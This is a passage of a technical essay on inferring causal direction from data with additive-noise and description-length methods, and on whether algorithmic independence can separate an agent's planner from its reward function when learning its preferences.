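The best-known exception is a straight line with a Gaussian cause and Gaussian noise, as in the first example. The third derivatives of ξ and ν are then zero, as are the second and third derivatives of f, so both sides of the equation are zero. When the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, a straight line is the only exception. Straight lines with other distributions are usually identifiable, but Hoyer and colleagues found that if f(x) = −x and both X and the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, a curved backward model fits perfectly. They also constructed an example in which X falls into separate clusters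 and f is flat within each one, so the joint distribution can be symmetrical between X and Y. Requiring positive densities rules this example out.

### A small example

Let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y = X² + N, where a fair coin decides whether N is 0 or 1. Hoyer and colleagues' theorem covers continuous variables, but the same asymmetry appears in this discrete example, which has six equally likely outcomes and is easy to check by hand.

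| Y | Probability of Y | X given Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2 |

In the forward direction, subtracting X² from Y leaves a fair coin toss whatever the value of X. A backward model would express X as a function of Y plus noise M, with M having the same distribution at every value of Y. The variance of X would then also be the same at every value of Y. But it is 1/4 when Y is 1, because X has two possible values there, and zero otherwise, so no additive noise model fits backwards.

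Y could still cause X, but this would require a suspicious coincidence between two processes. One would draw Y with the probabilities in the table, and the other would turn Y into X, tossing a coin only when Y is 1. The coincidence is that Y = 1, the only value that leads to a coin toss, is also exactly twice as likely as each of the others.

The match breaks if, for example, the first process changes so that all five values of Y are equally likely while the second stays the same. The forward noise N = Y − X² would then be 0 two-thirds of the time when X is 0, one-third when X is 1 and half when X is 2, so it would no longer be independent of X. But if X causes Y, changing how often each value of X occurs leaves the coin fair at every value of X.

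The example works because two values of X can lead to Y = 1. If the rule were Y = 2X + N, the six outcomes would give six different values of Y. Each value of Y would then determine X exactly, so a backward model with no noise would fit and the causal direction would not be identifiable.

For real measurements, Hoyer and colleagues fit a curve that predicts Y from X and test whether the residuals (Y minus the predictions) are independent of X. They then swap the variables and repeat the procedure. If only one direction passes, they accept it. If both pass, they can't tell the direction from the data, and if neither passes, the true process is more complicated than an additive noise model.

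One of Hoyer and colleagues' data sets records eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. They accepted the model in which the length of an eruption determines the wait until the next one. Its p-value was 0.5, meaning that independent residuals would look at least this dependent half the time. They rejected the reverse model, which had a p-value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. When they instead paired each wait with the eruption that followed it, they rejected the models in both directions.

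Hoyer and colleagues also tested altitude and temperature at 349 German weather stations. The p-value was 0.017 for altitude causing temperature and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. Both directions would fail at the 2 percent threshold they used in their simulations, so the conclusion that altitude causes temperature depends on the reverse model fitting far worse.

### Comparing description lengths

Janzing and Schölkopf give a more general version that doesn't require additive noise. It starts from the algorithmic Markov condition, which applies to single objects as well as to repeated measurements. Under this condition, given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no further information with anything it doesn't affect. If two objects share a lot of information, then one must have influenced the other or both must have a common cause. For example, if two essays contain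 the same long, unusual passage, one author copied from the other or both copied from a third.

The shared material must also be hard to produce independently. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, which are the start of π. The match doesn't prove that they conferred, because each could have computed the digits alone. A short program prints them, so the two strings share little algorithmic information, however long they are.

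The algorithmic Markov condition can't by itself settle the direction between two objects. Describing x and then y given x takes the same length, up to a constant, as describing y and then x given y. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a second postulate, about probability distributions. Imagine a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. The distribution P(X) is a property of the source, and the conditional distribution P(Y|X), the probability of each effect given its cause, is a property of the machine. If the two share information, something must connect the designs of the source and the machine, such as an engineer who built both. If nothing connects them, the shortest description of the joint distribution is simply the two separate descriptions put together. Up to a constant,

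K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

P(Y) and P(X|Y) also determine the joint distribution, so describing them separately can't take less space. If X causes Y, it follows that

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y))

Apart from the constant, the description in the causal direction is therefore never longer than the backward one. Janzing and Schölkopf use a counting argument to explain why it is usually shorter. Suppose there are 8 possible sources and 8 possible machines. Naming one of each takes 3 + 3 = 6 bits. But each of the 64 combinations can produce a different P(Y) and a different P(X|Y), so naming these two distributions separately takes 6 + 6 = 12 bits. This is the largest possible gap, since the backward description is never more than about twice as long as the forward one.

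In one of their examples, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = μ + λX plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The distribution of Y therefore combines two bell curves. In the forward direction, P(X) has no free parameters and P(Y|X) has three, μ, λ and σ. In the backward direction, P(Y) has the same three parameters. P(X|Y) is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability that X = 1 at each value of Y, and its two parameters are μ and the ratio λ/σ². If each parameter takes 20 bits, the forward description takes 60 bits and the backward one takes 100. The extra 40 bits repeat information in P(Y).

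If Y were the cause, the S-shaped curve would have to be centred exactly between the two bell curves, with a slope that suits their width and separation. If a machine's curve were anywhere else, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf would then find it plausible that Y causes X, because P(Y) and P(X|Y) would no longer share information.

Their postulate can also rule out both directions. If P(X) shares information with P(Y|X), and P(Y) shares information with P(X|Y), they conclude that the causal structure is something else, such as a hidden common cause or a feedback loop. A method that only picks the shorter description would still choose a direction.

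### Minimum description length

This comparison depends on K, which no program can compute for every object. Suppose some program could. We could then write a second program that computes K for each string in order until it finds one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, then prints that string. If the second program were only 10,000 bits long, this would be a contradiction, because it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. If the second program were longer than a million bits, we could raise the limit to a trillion, which adds only a few digits to the program.

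We can show that an object has a short description by finding one, but we can't in general show that no shorter one exists, because some of the shorter programs may run forever and no method can always tell which.

Minimum description length methods stand in for K by restricting the possible descriptions to a chosen family of models. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, describe the usual two-part version. For the direction from X to Y, the total length is

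L(X→Y) = L(M_X) + L(x|M_X) + L(M_Y|X) + L(y|x, M_Y|X)

The method adds the lengths of four descriptions: a model of the cause, the cause's data given that model, a model of the mechanism, and the effect's data given the mechanism model and the cause. It then computes the same sum for the other direction and picks the direction with the smaller total.

Counting the bits needed to describe both the model and the data discourages overfitting. A common rule adds half of log₂ n bits for each parameter, where n is the number of data points, so with 1,024 points each parameter adds 5 bits. If an extra parameter in the curve halves the typical size of the residuals, it shortens the description of the data by about one bit per point, or about 1,024 bits in all, so it is well worth including. A parameter that only fits noise usually shortens the description of the data by fewer bits than it adds to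 the model.

Janzing and Schölkopf's inequality concerns true distributions, not data, so this procedure doesn't obviously carry out their comparison. Marx and Vreeken show that it does in expectation, for distributions over finitely many values, when each L is replaced with the corresponding Kolmogorov complexity and the true distributions are used as the models. The expected total is then K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution, which is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it cancels and leaves the original comparison. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical method, with a limited family of curves and a finite sample, will pick the same direction.

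Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, found that practical methods neglect half of the comparison, the description length of the cause. LCUBE assumes that this length is the same whichever variable is the cause, and SLOPE treats the cause as if it were spread evenly over its range. These methods therefore choose a direction almost entirely by how well a curve predicts one variable from the other.

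Brogueira and Figueiredo tested this by measuring how well the neglected half alone ranked pairs by direction on real data, where 50 percent is chance. For four existing methods, it scored between 49 and 56 percent, while the complete methods scored between 68 and 81 percent. The methods' success is therefore good evidence that prediction in the causal direction tends to be simpler, but weak evidence about whether P(X) and P(Y|X) share information.

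### Tests on data with known causes

The standard real-world test is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection assembled by Mooij and colleagues. The first version had 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets, in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. They used knowledge of each subject to decide the true direction. For example, altitude affects temperature, and the age of an abalone, a kind of shellfish, affects the length of its shell. A method receives two columns of unlabelled numbers and has to decide which is the cause, so guessing scores 50 percent. Some pairs are closely related. For example, one matches an abalone's age with its total weight, and another matches its age with its shell weight. To avoid counting the same evidence several times, the pairs from each data set together count as one pair in the score.

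Hoyer and colleagues' original method scored 63 percent, plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 37 independent data sets, random guessing would do at least this well between 5 and 10 percent of the time. Mooij and colleagues had also compared 37 methods, which made it more likely that one would do well by luck. They calculated that, after correcting for this, a score of 65 percent would be statistically significant only with about 120 independent pairs. They concluded that the collection was too small to show that any particular method worked.

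The consistency of the additive noise methods was more encouraging. Those that tested residuals for independence scored between 63 and 85 percent across the real data and several kinds of simulated data, even though the simulations broke the assumption of additive noise. Information-geometric causal inference, a rival family of methods that looks for independence between the distribution of the cause and the shape of the function, was much less stable. Two of its versions fell to chance on the Tübingen pairs when Mooij and colleagues added random errors about a billionth of the size of the variables' spread. Rounding had left many repeated values in the data, and the added errors made them all different.

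Real data are still scarce. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) calls the Tübingen collection, which has grown to 108 pairs, the only widely accepted real-world data set in the field. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) repeats the warning from the collection's compilers that nobody established the causal directions by intervention and that some pairs may have hidden common causes.

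Accuracy on these pairs has risen modestly since 2014. Brogueira and Figueiredo ran 21 methods, which scored between 45.5 percent and 73.3 percent. SLOPE scored highest, and the original additive noise approach scored 60.4 percent. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) compared several methods without tuning them and required an answer for every pair. SLOPE scored 77.2 percent in this comparison. Its published score of 82.4 percent counted only the pairs for which it gave an answer.

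Stienstra's own method uses an ordinary file compressor in place of K. It rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts the values of Y by X, and compresses the differences between consecutive values. It then does the same with the variables swapped. If X causes Y, Y should usually change more smoothly when sorted by X than X does when sorted by Y, so it should compress better. The method has no adjustable parameters and scored 74.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 85 percent.

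Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because papers use different pairs and weights. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that the method SLOPPY scored 60.3 percent when every pair counted equally and 69.8 percent with the standard weights. FoundCause itself, a neural network trained to recognise causal structure, scored 76.5 percent with equal weights and 68.4 percent with the standard ones. The best current methods get about 70 to 77 percent of the pairs right and reverse cause and effect in the rest.

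Some of the errors come from the exception that Hoyer and colleagues identified. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applied two versions of a statistical test to 98 of the pairs. The pairs that the test couldn't decide had an average correlation of 0.49, which suggests that many of them were nearly linear. When required to give a direction for every pair, the two versions scored 66.3 and 54.1 percent.

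Scores above chance show that real data contain clues about causal direction, but the clues may not come from independent mechanisms. Stienstra tested the compression method on reversible functions with no noise, where theory predicts no asymmetry and so a score of about 50 percent. The method scored 78 percent on one S-shaped curve and 0 percent on a cubic. Part of its score evidently depends on how rounding interacts with the curve's shape.

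Simulated data give another reason for caution. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested several methods, including their own, RDMDL, on the Tübingen pairs and on simulations with known noise. RDMDL measures the description length of the cause more carefully.

| Method | Tübingen pairs | Simulated, additive noise | Simulated, multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 73.3% | 18% | 7% |
| RDMDL | 71.9% | 49% | 6% |
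| bQCD | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPI | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| LCUBE | 58.9% | 100% | 100% |

SLOPE was the best of these methods on real data and almost always wrong on the simulations with multiplicative noise, while LCUBE was perfect on both simulations and the worst on real data. A score of 7 percent means that the data contained information about the direction, but the method inferred the wrong one. Good results on one kind of data therefore don't show that a method will work on another.

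### Misspecified noise

Additive noise has the same spread at every value of the cause, and many real relationships break this rule. In the abalone data, for example, the spread of shell lengths changes with age. Location-scale noise models allow for this by setting

Y = f(X) + g(X)N, with N independent of X and g(X) positive

The function g controls the spread of the noise at each value of X. The causal direction is still identifiable except in special cases. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* (2026) used 99 Tübingen pairs to test a method that allows the spread to vary. The method scored 71.1 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for CAM, which assumes additive noise.

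*Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) extends Hoyer and colleagues' test in this way. Its method, LOSCAR, uses a neural network trained on many tables of data to estimate the average and spread of Y at each X. It subtracts the average, divides by the spread, and tests whether what remains is independent of X. On 19 sets of test data, mostly simulated, LOSCAR averaged 90.0 percent and CAM 75.1 percent.

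High averages like these may not hold on real data. ROCHE, another method that allows the spread to vary, averaged 89.5 percent on the same 19 sets, but Brogueira and Figueiredo measured only 53.0 percent for it on the Tübingen pairs.

Klippert and colleagues also used data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal connections are known by design. The task is to recover the whole network of 39 direct connections among its 20 variables. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of true connections found with the share of proposed connections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect answer. LOSCAR scored 0.43. A version that used the same neural network but assumed additive noise scored 0.015, so nearly all of LOSCAR's score on this device depended on not making that assumption. FoundCause scored 0.69, and a similar network called CDFM scored 0.73. Klippert and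 colleagues caution that these two are hard to compare with the other methods, because the process that generates the tunnel's data was already known.

### Hidden mediators and hidden causes

A relationship can fail to have additive noise even when every step within it does. Meier, Hiremath and colleagues (2025), in *When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators*, studied cases in which X affects Y through an intermediate variable, or mediator, that nobody recorded. In their example, X, E₁ and E₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and

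Z = X² + E₁

Y = Z² + E₂

Each step is an additive noise model. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = X⁴ + 2X²E₁ + E₁² + E₂

The term 2X²E₁ multiplies the noise by X², so the residuals spread out as X moves away from zero and the test rejects the true direction. Meier and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, tests of this kind fail to identify the direction whenever Y depends nonlinearly on a hidden mediator. If Y depends linearly on the mediator, the noise stays additive and the ordinary test still works.

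In this example, the shape of the noise changes with X as well as its spread, so allowing only the spread to vary would not fully solve the problem. The noise is E₁² + E₂ when X is zero, which is strongly skewed, but it is nearly a symmetrical bell curve when X is large, because 2X²E₁ dominates. Meier and colleagues developed a method that adds artificial noise to each variable and trains a model to predict that noise, with the other variable as an input. It picks as the cause the input that the predicted noise depends on less. They proved that the method works, given enough data, when no mediator is hidden. It also did well in their simulations with hidden mediators, but they could only conjecture a similar guarantee for that case.

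A hidden common cause creates a different problem, since neither direction is correct. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which X caused Y and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. The compression method picked the labelled direction in 88.6 percent of the direct pairs and 50.6 percent of the hidden-cause pairs. Its scores were also much closer to zero for the hidden-cause pairs, which gives a user some warning. SLOPE's scores gave no such warning on the same pairs.

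Requiring a method to choose a direction can hide these failures. For example, when LOSCAR's test rejects both directions, the method can still return the one that fits better. Klippert and colleagues note that rejection of both directions is better interpreted as a sign of a hidden common cause or a wrong model.

In all these tests, the observer has measurements of both variables. With the altitude and temperature of every station, for example, a method can try both directions and check whether the residuals are independent of the presumed cause. Only the direction is unknown, and there are two possibilities. An observer of an agent's behaviour has much less information, because they can see the policy but not the planner or the reward function.

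## What independence rules out among planners and rewards

Researchers have proposed using causal structure to isolate human preferences. The proposals closest to a test of independence come from Moreno Casares, a quantum-computing researcher from Madrid. In November 2021, Moreno Casares posted *A FLI postdoctoral grant application*, which seeks a procedure for recovering both an agent's goal and a causal model of its world from the agent's behaviour. It suggests causal versions of inverse reinforcement learning, but warns that observation alone does not generally reveal causal structure, so the observer would have to choose interventions.

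*An Open Philanthropy grant proposal* followed on the Alignment Forum around the start of 2022. It concerns causal representation learning, a set of methods that try to find the high-level causes behind raw data such as images or text and represent them as separate mechanisms. Moreno Casares claimed that human preferences have a causal structure, and that learning it could separate what people care about from what merely accompanies it. An AI system that learned preferences this way might continue to serve people in unfamiliar circumstances. According to the proposal, this depends on how well the methods find independent mechanisms in our preferences and on how consistent those preferences are. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, accepted the proposal, but Moreno Casares postponed the work.

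A later version, *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization*, suggests starting with a small simulated world in which the observer can see everything except the preferences. It warns that preferences may not be identifiable in some situations, and that hidden features may prevent an observer from testing for those situations.

Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply causal ideas to the comparisons people make between a language model's answers. One problem they identify is that a user's objectives can be a confounder, or hidden common cause. Suppose programmers ask most of the questions about code and also like short answers. A reward model could then learn that short answers suit questions about code, and serve a beginner badly. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar want reward models that work for new questions and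 users, which is a different aim from separating what users want from what they believe.

Moreno Casares's proposals do not specify which planners and reward functions would remain if the mechanisms were independent. The definitions of Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic mutual information are precise enough to determine this.

### Comparing the planner with the reward

Suppose an observer accepts a decomposition only if its planner and reward function share no information. The shared information is

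I(p:R) = K(p) + K(R) − K(p,R)

Any program that outputs both the planner and the reward can be modified to output only the planner, so K(p,R) is at least K(p), up to a small constant. Substituting this into the formula gives I(p:R) ≤ K(R). The same argument with p and R swapped gives I(p:R) ≤ K(p), so the planner and reward can't share more information than the simpler one contains.

Every degenerate pair passes the independence test because either its planner or its reward is trivial. If an indifferent planner stores a 10,000-bit policy and the zero reward takes 5 bits to describe, the two share at most about 5 bits of information.

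The true planner and reward may share more information than the indifferent pair. Suppose a football fan judges most things soberly but always overrates the chances of one club. The club appears in the fan's reward function, because the fan wants it to win, and in the planner, because the bias concerns only that club. Specifying one club out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the true planner and reward share about 10 bits. An observer who chose the pair with the least shared information would therefore prefer the indifferent pair to the true one.

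Causal discovery avoids this problem because the weather-station data include measured altitudes, so no method can explain the data by assuming that every station has the same altitude. Nobody has measured the planner or the reward, so a decomposition can leave either one empty.

### Adding the environment

The observer does know the environment, and can compare the planner and reward with that. Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed, so their planner needs only a reward function as input. Suppose instead that the planner also takes a description of the environment, E, so that p(R,E) = π. There are now three mechanisms, and they are independent if describing them together saves nothing:

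K(p,R,E) = K(p) + K(R) + K(E), up to a constant.

Consider a maze with 100 junctions in a row. Each junction has a left door and a right door. One leads to the next junction and the other to a dead end, and both lock behind anyone who goes through. The builder tosses a coin at each junction to decide which door is correct. A woman studies a map of the maze and then walks straight to the exit. We also know that she would take the correct door if she started at any other junction.

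One explanation is that she wants to reach the exit and can search a map for a route. Another is that she wants to take exactly these turns, left at the first junction, right at the second and so on, and gets a reward of 1 for each. A third is that she wants nothing, and her planner stores the 100 turns and replays them.

The list of correct turns almost certainly can't be described in much less than 100 bits. The reward for each correct turn and the planner that replays the turns both contain this list, so each shares about 100 bits with the maze. If her wants had been settled before the builder tossed the coins, the chance of their matching all 100 tosses would have been about one in 10³⁰. The goal of reaching the exit and the search procedure don't include any particular turn, so they share no information with the maze.

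To compare description lengths, suppose that the search procedure takes 60 bits and the goal of reaching the exit takes 20. Suppose also that a planner that replays stored turns, or one that picks the largest immediate reward, takes 10 bits plus anything it stores. Finally, assume that a reward function takes 5 bits plus any list it contains, and that the maze takes 100 bits in every row.

| Planner | Reward function | K(p) | K(R) | Sum of separate lengths, with maze | Joint length, with maze | Shared |
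|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the map | 1 at the exit | 60 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Replays stored turns | 0 everywhere | 110 | 5 | 215 | 115 | 100 |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for each correct turn | 10 | 105 | 215 | 115 | 100 |
| Decodes the reward with a stored key | Turns in code | 110 | 105 | 315 | 215 | 100 |

The coded pair in the last row shows why comparing the parts two at a time isn't enough. Its planner stores 100 new coin tosses as a key. For each junction, its reward function records "same" if the correct turn matches the key and "different" if it doesn't. Without the key, this record looks like another 100 random tosses, so the reward shares no information with the maze. The key shares no information with the maze or the reward either. But any two of the three determine the third, so describing all three together takes 100 fewer bits than describing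 them separately. The observer therefore has to check that all the parts are jointly independent.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that a mixture of two degenerate pairs could satisfy a requirement that the planner and the reward be equally complex. Such a mixture fails the independence requirement, because if the planner stores 50 of the turns and the reward function lists the other 50, the overlap with the maze is still 100 bits in total.

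### Separate and joint description lengths

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about simplicity concerns the joint length of the decomposition, where every part that needs the list of turns can share one copy. The joint description takes 115 bits if the planner replays the turns and 180 bits if it searches for the exit. A simplicity prior based on joint length would therefore favour the replaying planner by 65 bits, or odds of about 37 billion billion to one.

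If both the maze and the planner contain the list, adding the separate lengths counts it twice. The replaying planner and zero reward then take 215 bits with the maze, compared with 180 for the search and the exit. The 35-bit difference now favours the search by about 34 billion to one.

More mazes would widen this gap. With ten such mazes, replaying needs 1,000 stored turns, while the search procedure and the goal stay the same. The separate lengths total 2,015 bits for replaying and 1,080 for searching. The joint lengths are 1,015 and 1,080 bits, so replaying is still 65 bits shorter by the joint measure.

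Janzing and Schölkopf count the description length of each mechanism separately in larger causal graphs as well as in pairs of variables. If the same list appears in two mechanisms, the match needs an explanation.

The separate count doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it makes an assumption that the theorem doesn't. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* describes normative assumptions as the source of the information that the policy lacks. Independence could supply some of that information. It is an unusual candidate because it concerns where information came from and doesn't directly define what counts as a mistake.

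### Decompositions that still pass

Independence does not rule out the negated pair, which gives the exit a reward of −1 and has the planner search the map for the route with the lowest reward. Neither the reward nor the planner refers to a particular turn, and both are about as long as the originals.

This case follows from a general rule, which Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) use in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*. If two objects share no information, the first also shares none with anything that a short program can compute from the second. A short program can negate a planner and a reward function, so if the original pair shares no information with the maze, neither does the negated pair. By the same rule, negating both the planner and the reward function adds no shared information between them.

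Any other short, reversible recoding passes too. For example, we could put the reward at the entrance and give the planner an extra step that swaps the entrance and the exit before it searches. On this account, the woman wants to be at the entrance and always confuses it with the exit. There are about a million 20-bit programs, and each one that performs a reversible recoding gives another decomposition that fits her behaviour and passes.

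Unlike a recoding, a degenerate pair leaves almost no information in the reward function, but it can also pass if it stores the woman's goal instead of her turns. Any pair that passes can be turned into a degenerate pair of this kind. The new planner runs the old planner on the old reward and ignores whatever reward it receives, and the new reward is zero everywhere. A short program can build the new planner from the old pair, so the new planner shares nothing with the maze. The zero reward shares almost nothing with the planner or the maze. In the maze example, the new pair describes a woman who has no desires but whose planner always searches for the exit.

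So for every decomposition that passes, an indifferent pair also passes. Comparing the decomposition with the environment can show that the agent does not contain a copy of the environment, but not how to divide what the agent contains between a planner and a reward function. Comparing the planner with the reward can't show this either, because a trivial reward always passes that comparison.

Simplicity gives little further help. The indifferent planner in this example contains the original pair and a wrapper, so Kokotajlo's argument suggests that it should be a few bits longer than the pair. However, a procedure that can search only for exits may be shorter than one that accepts any goal, so the indifferent planner could turn out to be shorter.

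Armstrong anticipated this kind of difficulty in the exchange with Kokotajlo. He wasn't too worried about the original degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would be enough to exclude them. But he thought other pairs, almost as degenerate, would then take their place. An observer who added enough information to exclude those too would essentially have defined the right pair by hand.

### A mistake or an unusual wish

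Independence also fails to separate a false belief from an unusual preference. Suppose a man takes the correct door at every junction except the 37th, where he goes into the dead end and stays there. If we start him at any later junction, he walks to the exit.

He may want to reach the exit but have a false belief about which door is correct at junction 37. Or he may know the whole map and value that dead end at 2 and the exit at 1. The doors lock behind him, so once he has passed the dead end, he can't return to it and heads for the exit. Both explanations fit what he does at all 100 junctions.

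The false belief is one error in his copy of the map. Describing either that error or the unusual preference requires naming a junction, which takes about 7 bits. Neither explanation depends on how any of the coins landed, so both are independent of the maze, and the observer is in the same position as someone who watches Alice call at the poker table.

### Uninformative mazes and learned preferences

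The maze example depends on choosing the correct doors by coin toss. If the left door were correct at every junction, the maze would contain only a few bits of information, so a planner that always turned left could share only a few bits with it. The comparison would have almost no power to reject that planner. The same is true of a maze whose doors follow the binary digits of π, because a short program could generate the correct turns.

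An observer can't compute K, so in practice it helps to know how the environment came about. A builder who lays out a maze by tossing coins after a person's wants are fixed can be confident that any long match is not a coincidence, while an observer who finds the maze already built has to judge how surprising the match is.

A more serious problem is that the true reward function may share information with the environment. Suppose an engineer trains a program to get through the maze by giving it a reward of 1 for each correct turn. If the program's true reward function comes to favor exactly those turns, it shares 100 bits with the maze, and the observer will reject it. The comparison correctly detects a connection between the reward and the maze, but that connection doesn't prove the decomposition false.

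Janzing and colleagues build this exception into their principle. They expect a system's initial state to be independent of the mechanism that acts on it only if the state was prepared without knowledge of the mechanism. Human preferences often don't meet this condition. The human taste for sweet food carries information about which foods gave our ancestors energy. Someone who has walked the same way to work for twenty years may have come to like the route for its own sake. Preferences can also shape the environment, as when a gardener lays out a path with a favourite set of turns.

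Learning causes a similar difficulty for beliefs. Suppose the woman had no map and memorized all 100 correct turns by exploring the maze many times. If we count her beliefs as part of her planner, her true planner shares 100 bits with the maze, so independence rules it out.

The natural repair is to treat beliefs as a separate part that can share information with the environment, since the environment caused them, but this would again allow the replaying planner. Only her goal and her way of learning would have to be independent of the maze. A woman who has no goal and follows the 100 turns out of habit also learned those turns from the maze. An observer who allows learned beliefs but forbids learned habits has already decided whether the stored turns are beliefs or habits.

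### Separating belief from value in prices

Independence can do more when the observer already knows how beliefs and preferences combine. In the raffle example, taking logarithms turns the product of chance and worth into a sum:

log willingness to pay = log believed chance + log value

We can write this as w = b + v. Suppose there are many buyers, and b and v are statistically independent across them, so buyers with high hopes value the prize no more or less on average than other buyers. This is ordinary statistical independence across a population, whereas the maze comparison concerned single objects.

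One price from each buyer still isn't enough to separate b from v. If w is normally distributed with a variance of 2, b and v might each have a variance of 1, or b might have 0.2 and v 1.8. Every such division fits the data perfectly.

Two prices that share a belief can settle the matter. Suppose each buyer states a limit for two tickets with the same chance of winning, one for a bicycle and one for a camera:

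w₁ = b + v₁

w₂ = b + v₂

If b, v₁ and v₂ are all independent of one another, the two prices vary together only because of the shared belief, so their covariance equals the variance of b. If the prices have variances of 3 and 2 and a covariance of 1, then b has a variance of 1, v₁ has 2 and v₂ has 1.

Kotlarski's lemma, which the mathematician Ignacy Kotlarski published in 1967, extends this from variances to whole distributions. It uses characteristic functions, which encode a distribution and turn sums of independent quantities into products. Let φ(s,t) be the average of exp(i(sw₁ + tw₂)) over all buyers. Independence means that

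φ(s,t) = φ_b(s+t) φ_v₁(s) φ_v₂(t)

Differentiating this with respect to s, setting s to zero, and dividing by φ(0,t) cancels the camera's value. If we also measure v₁ so that its average is zero, only the derivative of log φ_b(t) remains. Integrating from zero gives φ_b, which determines the distribution of beliefs, and dividing it out gives the distributions of both values. The lemma requires that the characteristic functions are never zero, which holds for bell curves and many other common distributions.

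Setting the average of v₁ to zero is a choice of scale. If every buyer's believed chance were half as large and every prize were worth twice as much, all the prices would stay the same. The lemma therefore fixes the shape and spread of each distribution but not its position. Some positions are impossible because no probability can exceed 1, but the observer needs an outside fact, such as the average chance buyers believe they have, to fix the position.

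The lemma also describes the population better than it describes any one buyer. Suppose b, v₁ and v₂ follow bell curves with a variance of 1. After the observer sees both of a buyer's prices, their uncertainty about that buyer's b still has a variance of 1/3. If they saw the buyer's prices for nine tickets, each for a different prize, the variance would fall to 1/10.

The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the shared component is the belief. Wealthy buyers may pay more for everything, in which case the lemma would include wealth in what the observer calls belief. If the two tickets were instead for the same prize in two different draws, the shared component would be the value. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the observer needs other information to tell whether the shared component is belief or value.

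The other assumption is independence itself. Suppose buyers value a prize more when they think they are likely to win it, so that v₁ = 0.5b + u₁ and v₂ = 0.5b + u₂, where b, u₁ and u₂ are independent. If b has a variance of 1, its covariance with each value is 0.5. The prices are now w₁ = 1.5b + u₁ and w₂ = 1.5b + u₂, which is what the observer would see if beliefs were 1.5b and values were independent of them. The observer will therefore conclude that beliefs have a variance of 2.25 instead of 1, and no amount of data on these two prices can reveal the error.

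Asking buyers for their beliefs can reveal it. If value is independent of belief, a regression of w on b has a slope of 1. In this example, the slope is

(variance of b + covariance of b and v) / variance of b = (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5

However, people report their beliefs imprecisely, and random errors in the reports pull the slope towards zero. Errors with a variance of 0.5 would raise the denominator to 1.5 and bring the observed slope back to 1, the value expected under independence, even though independence is false.

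The negated pairs and recodings of the maze don't arise in the raffle because the observer has assumed how buyers plan, namely that everyone multiplies a chance by a value and pays up to the result. If some buyers ignored small chances, or enjoyed bidding itself, an observer using the lemma would attribute those effects to belief or value and see no sign of the error.

### Laws of nature and initial conditions

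In his 2019 reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kokotajlo drew a parallel with physics, where physicists explain what they see by combining laws and initial conditions that they can't observe separately. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L the laws of nature and H its complete history, so that L(C) = H. One degenerate pair has an empty universe and a law stating that H happens. Another has initial conditions that already contain all of H and a law that does nothing. Both pairs can be almost as short as the shortest description of H.

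A degenerate law has absurd implications about what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo asked what would have followed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the law is simply that H happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. He thought most philosophers of science would reject an argument that implied physicists can't rule out such laws by preferring simple theories.

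Independence alone doesn't rule out the empty universe or the law that does nothing, for the same reason it doesn't rule out the degenerate planners and rewards. The empty universe contains almost no information, so it shares almost none with any law. The law that does nothing also contains almost none, so it shares almost none with any initial conditions.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post agreed that the argument applies to physics but thought it was more likely to succeed for preferences. If a law found by such a search gave good answers about other circumstances, the commenter would expect this to be because physics really works by some simple dynamics that stay the same whatever the starting state. But the commenter would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

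Another commenter pointed out that we have far more data about laws of nature than about planners. A law of nature turns each state of the world into the next, so a single history contains a huge number of its inputs and outputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but we see only one policy for each person and never see the reward function that went into it.

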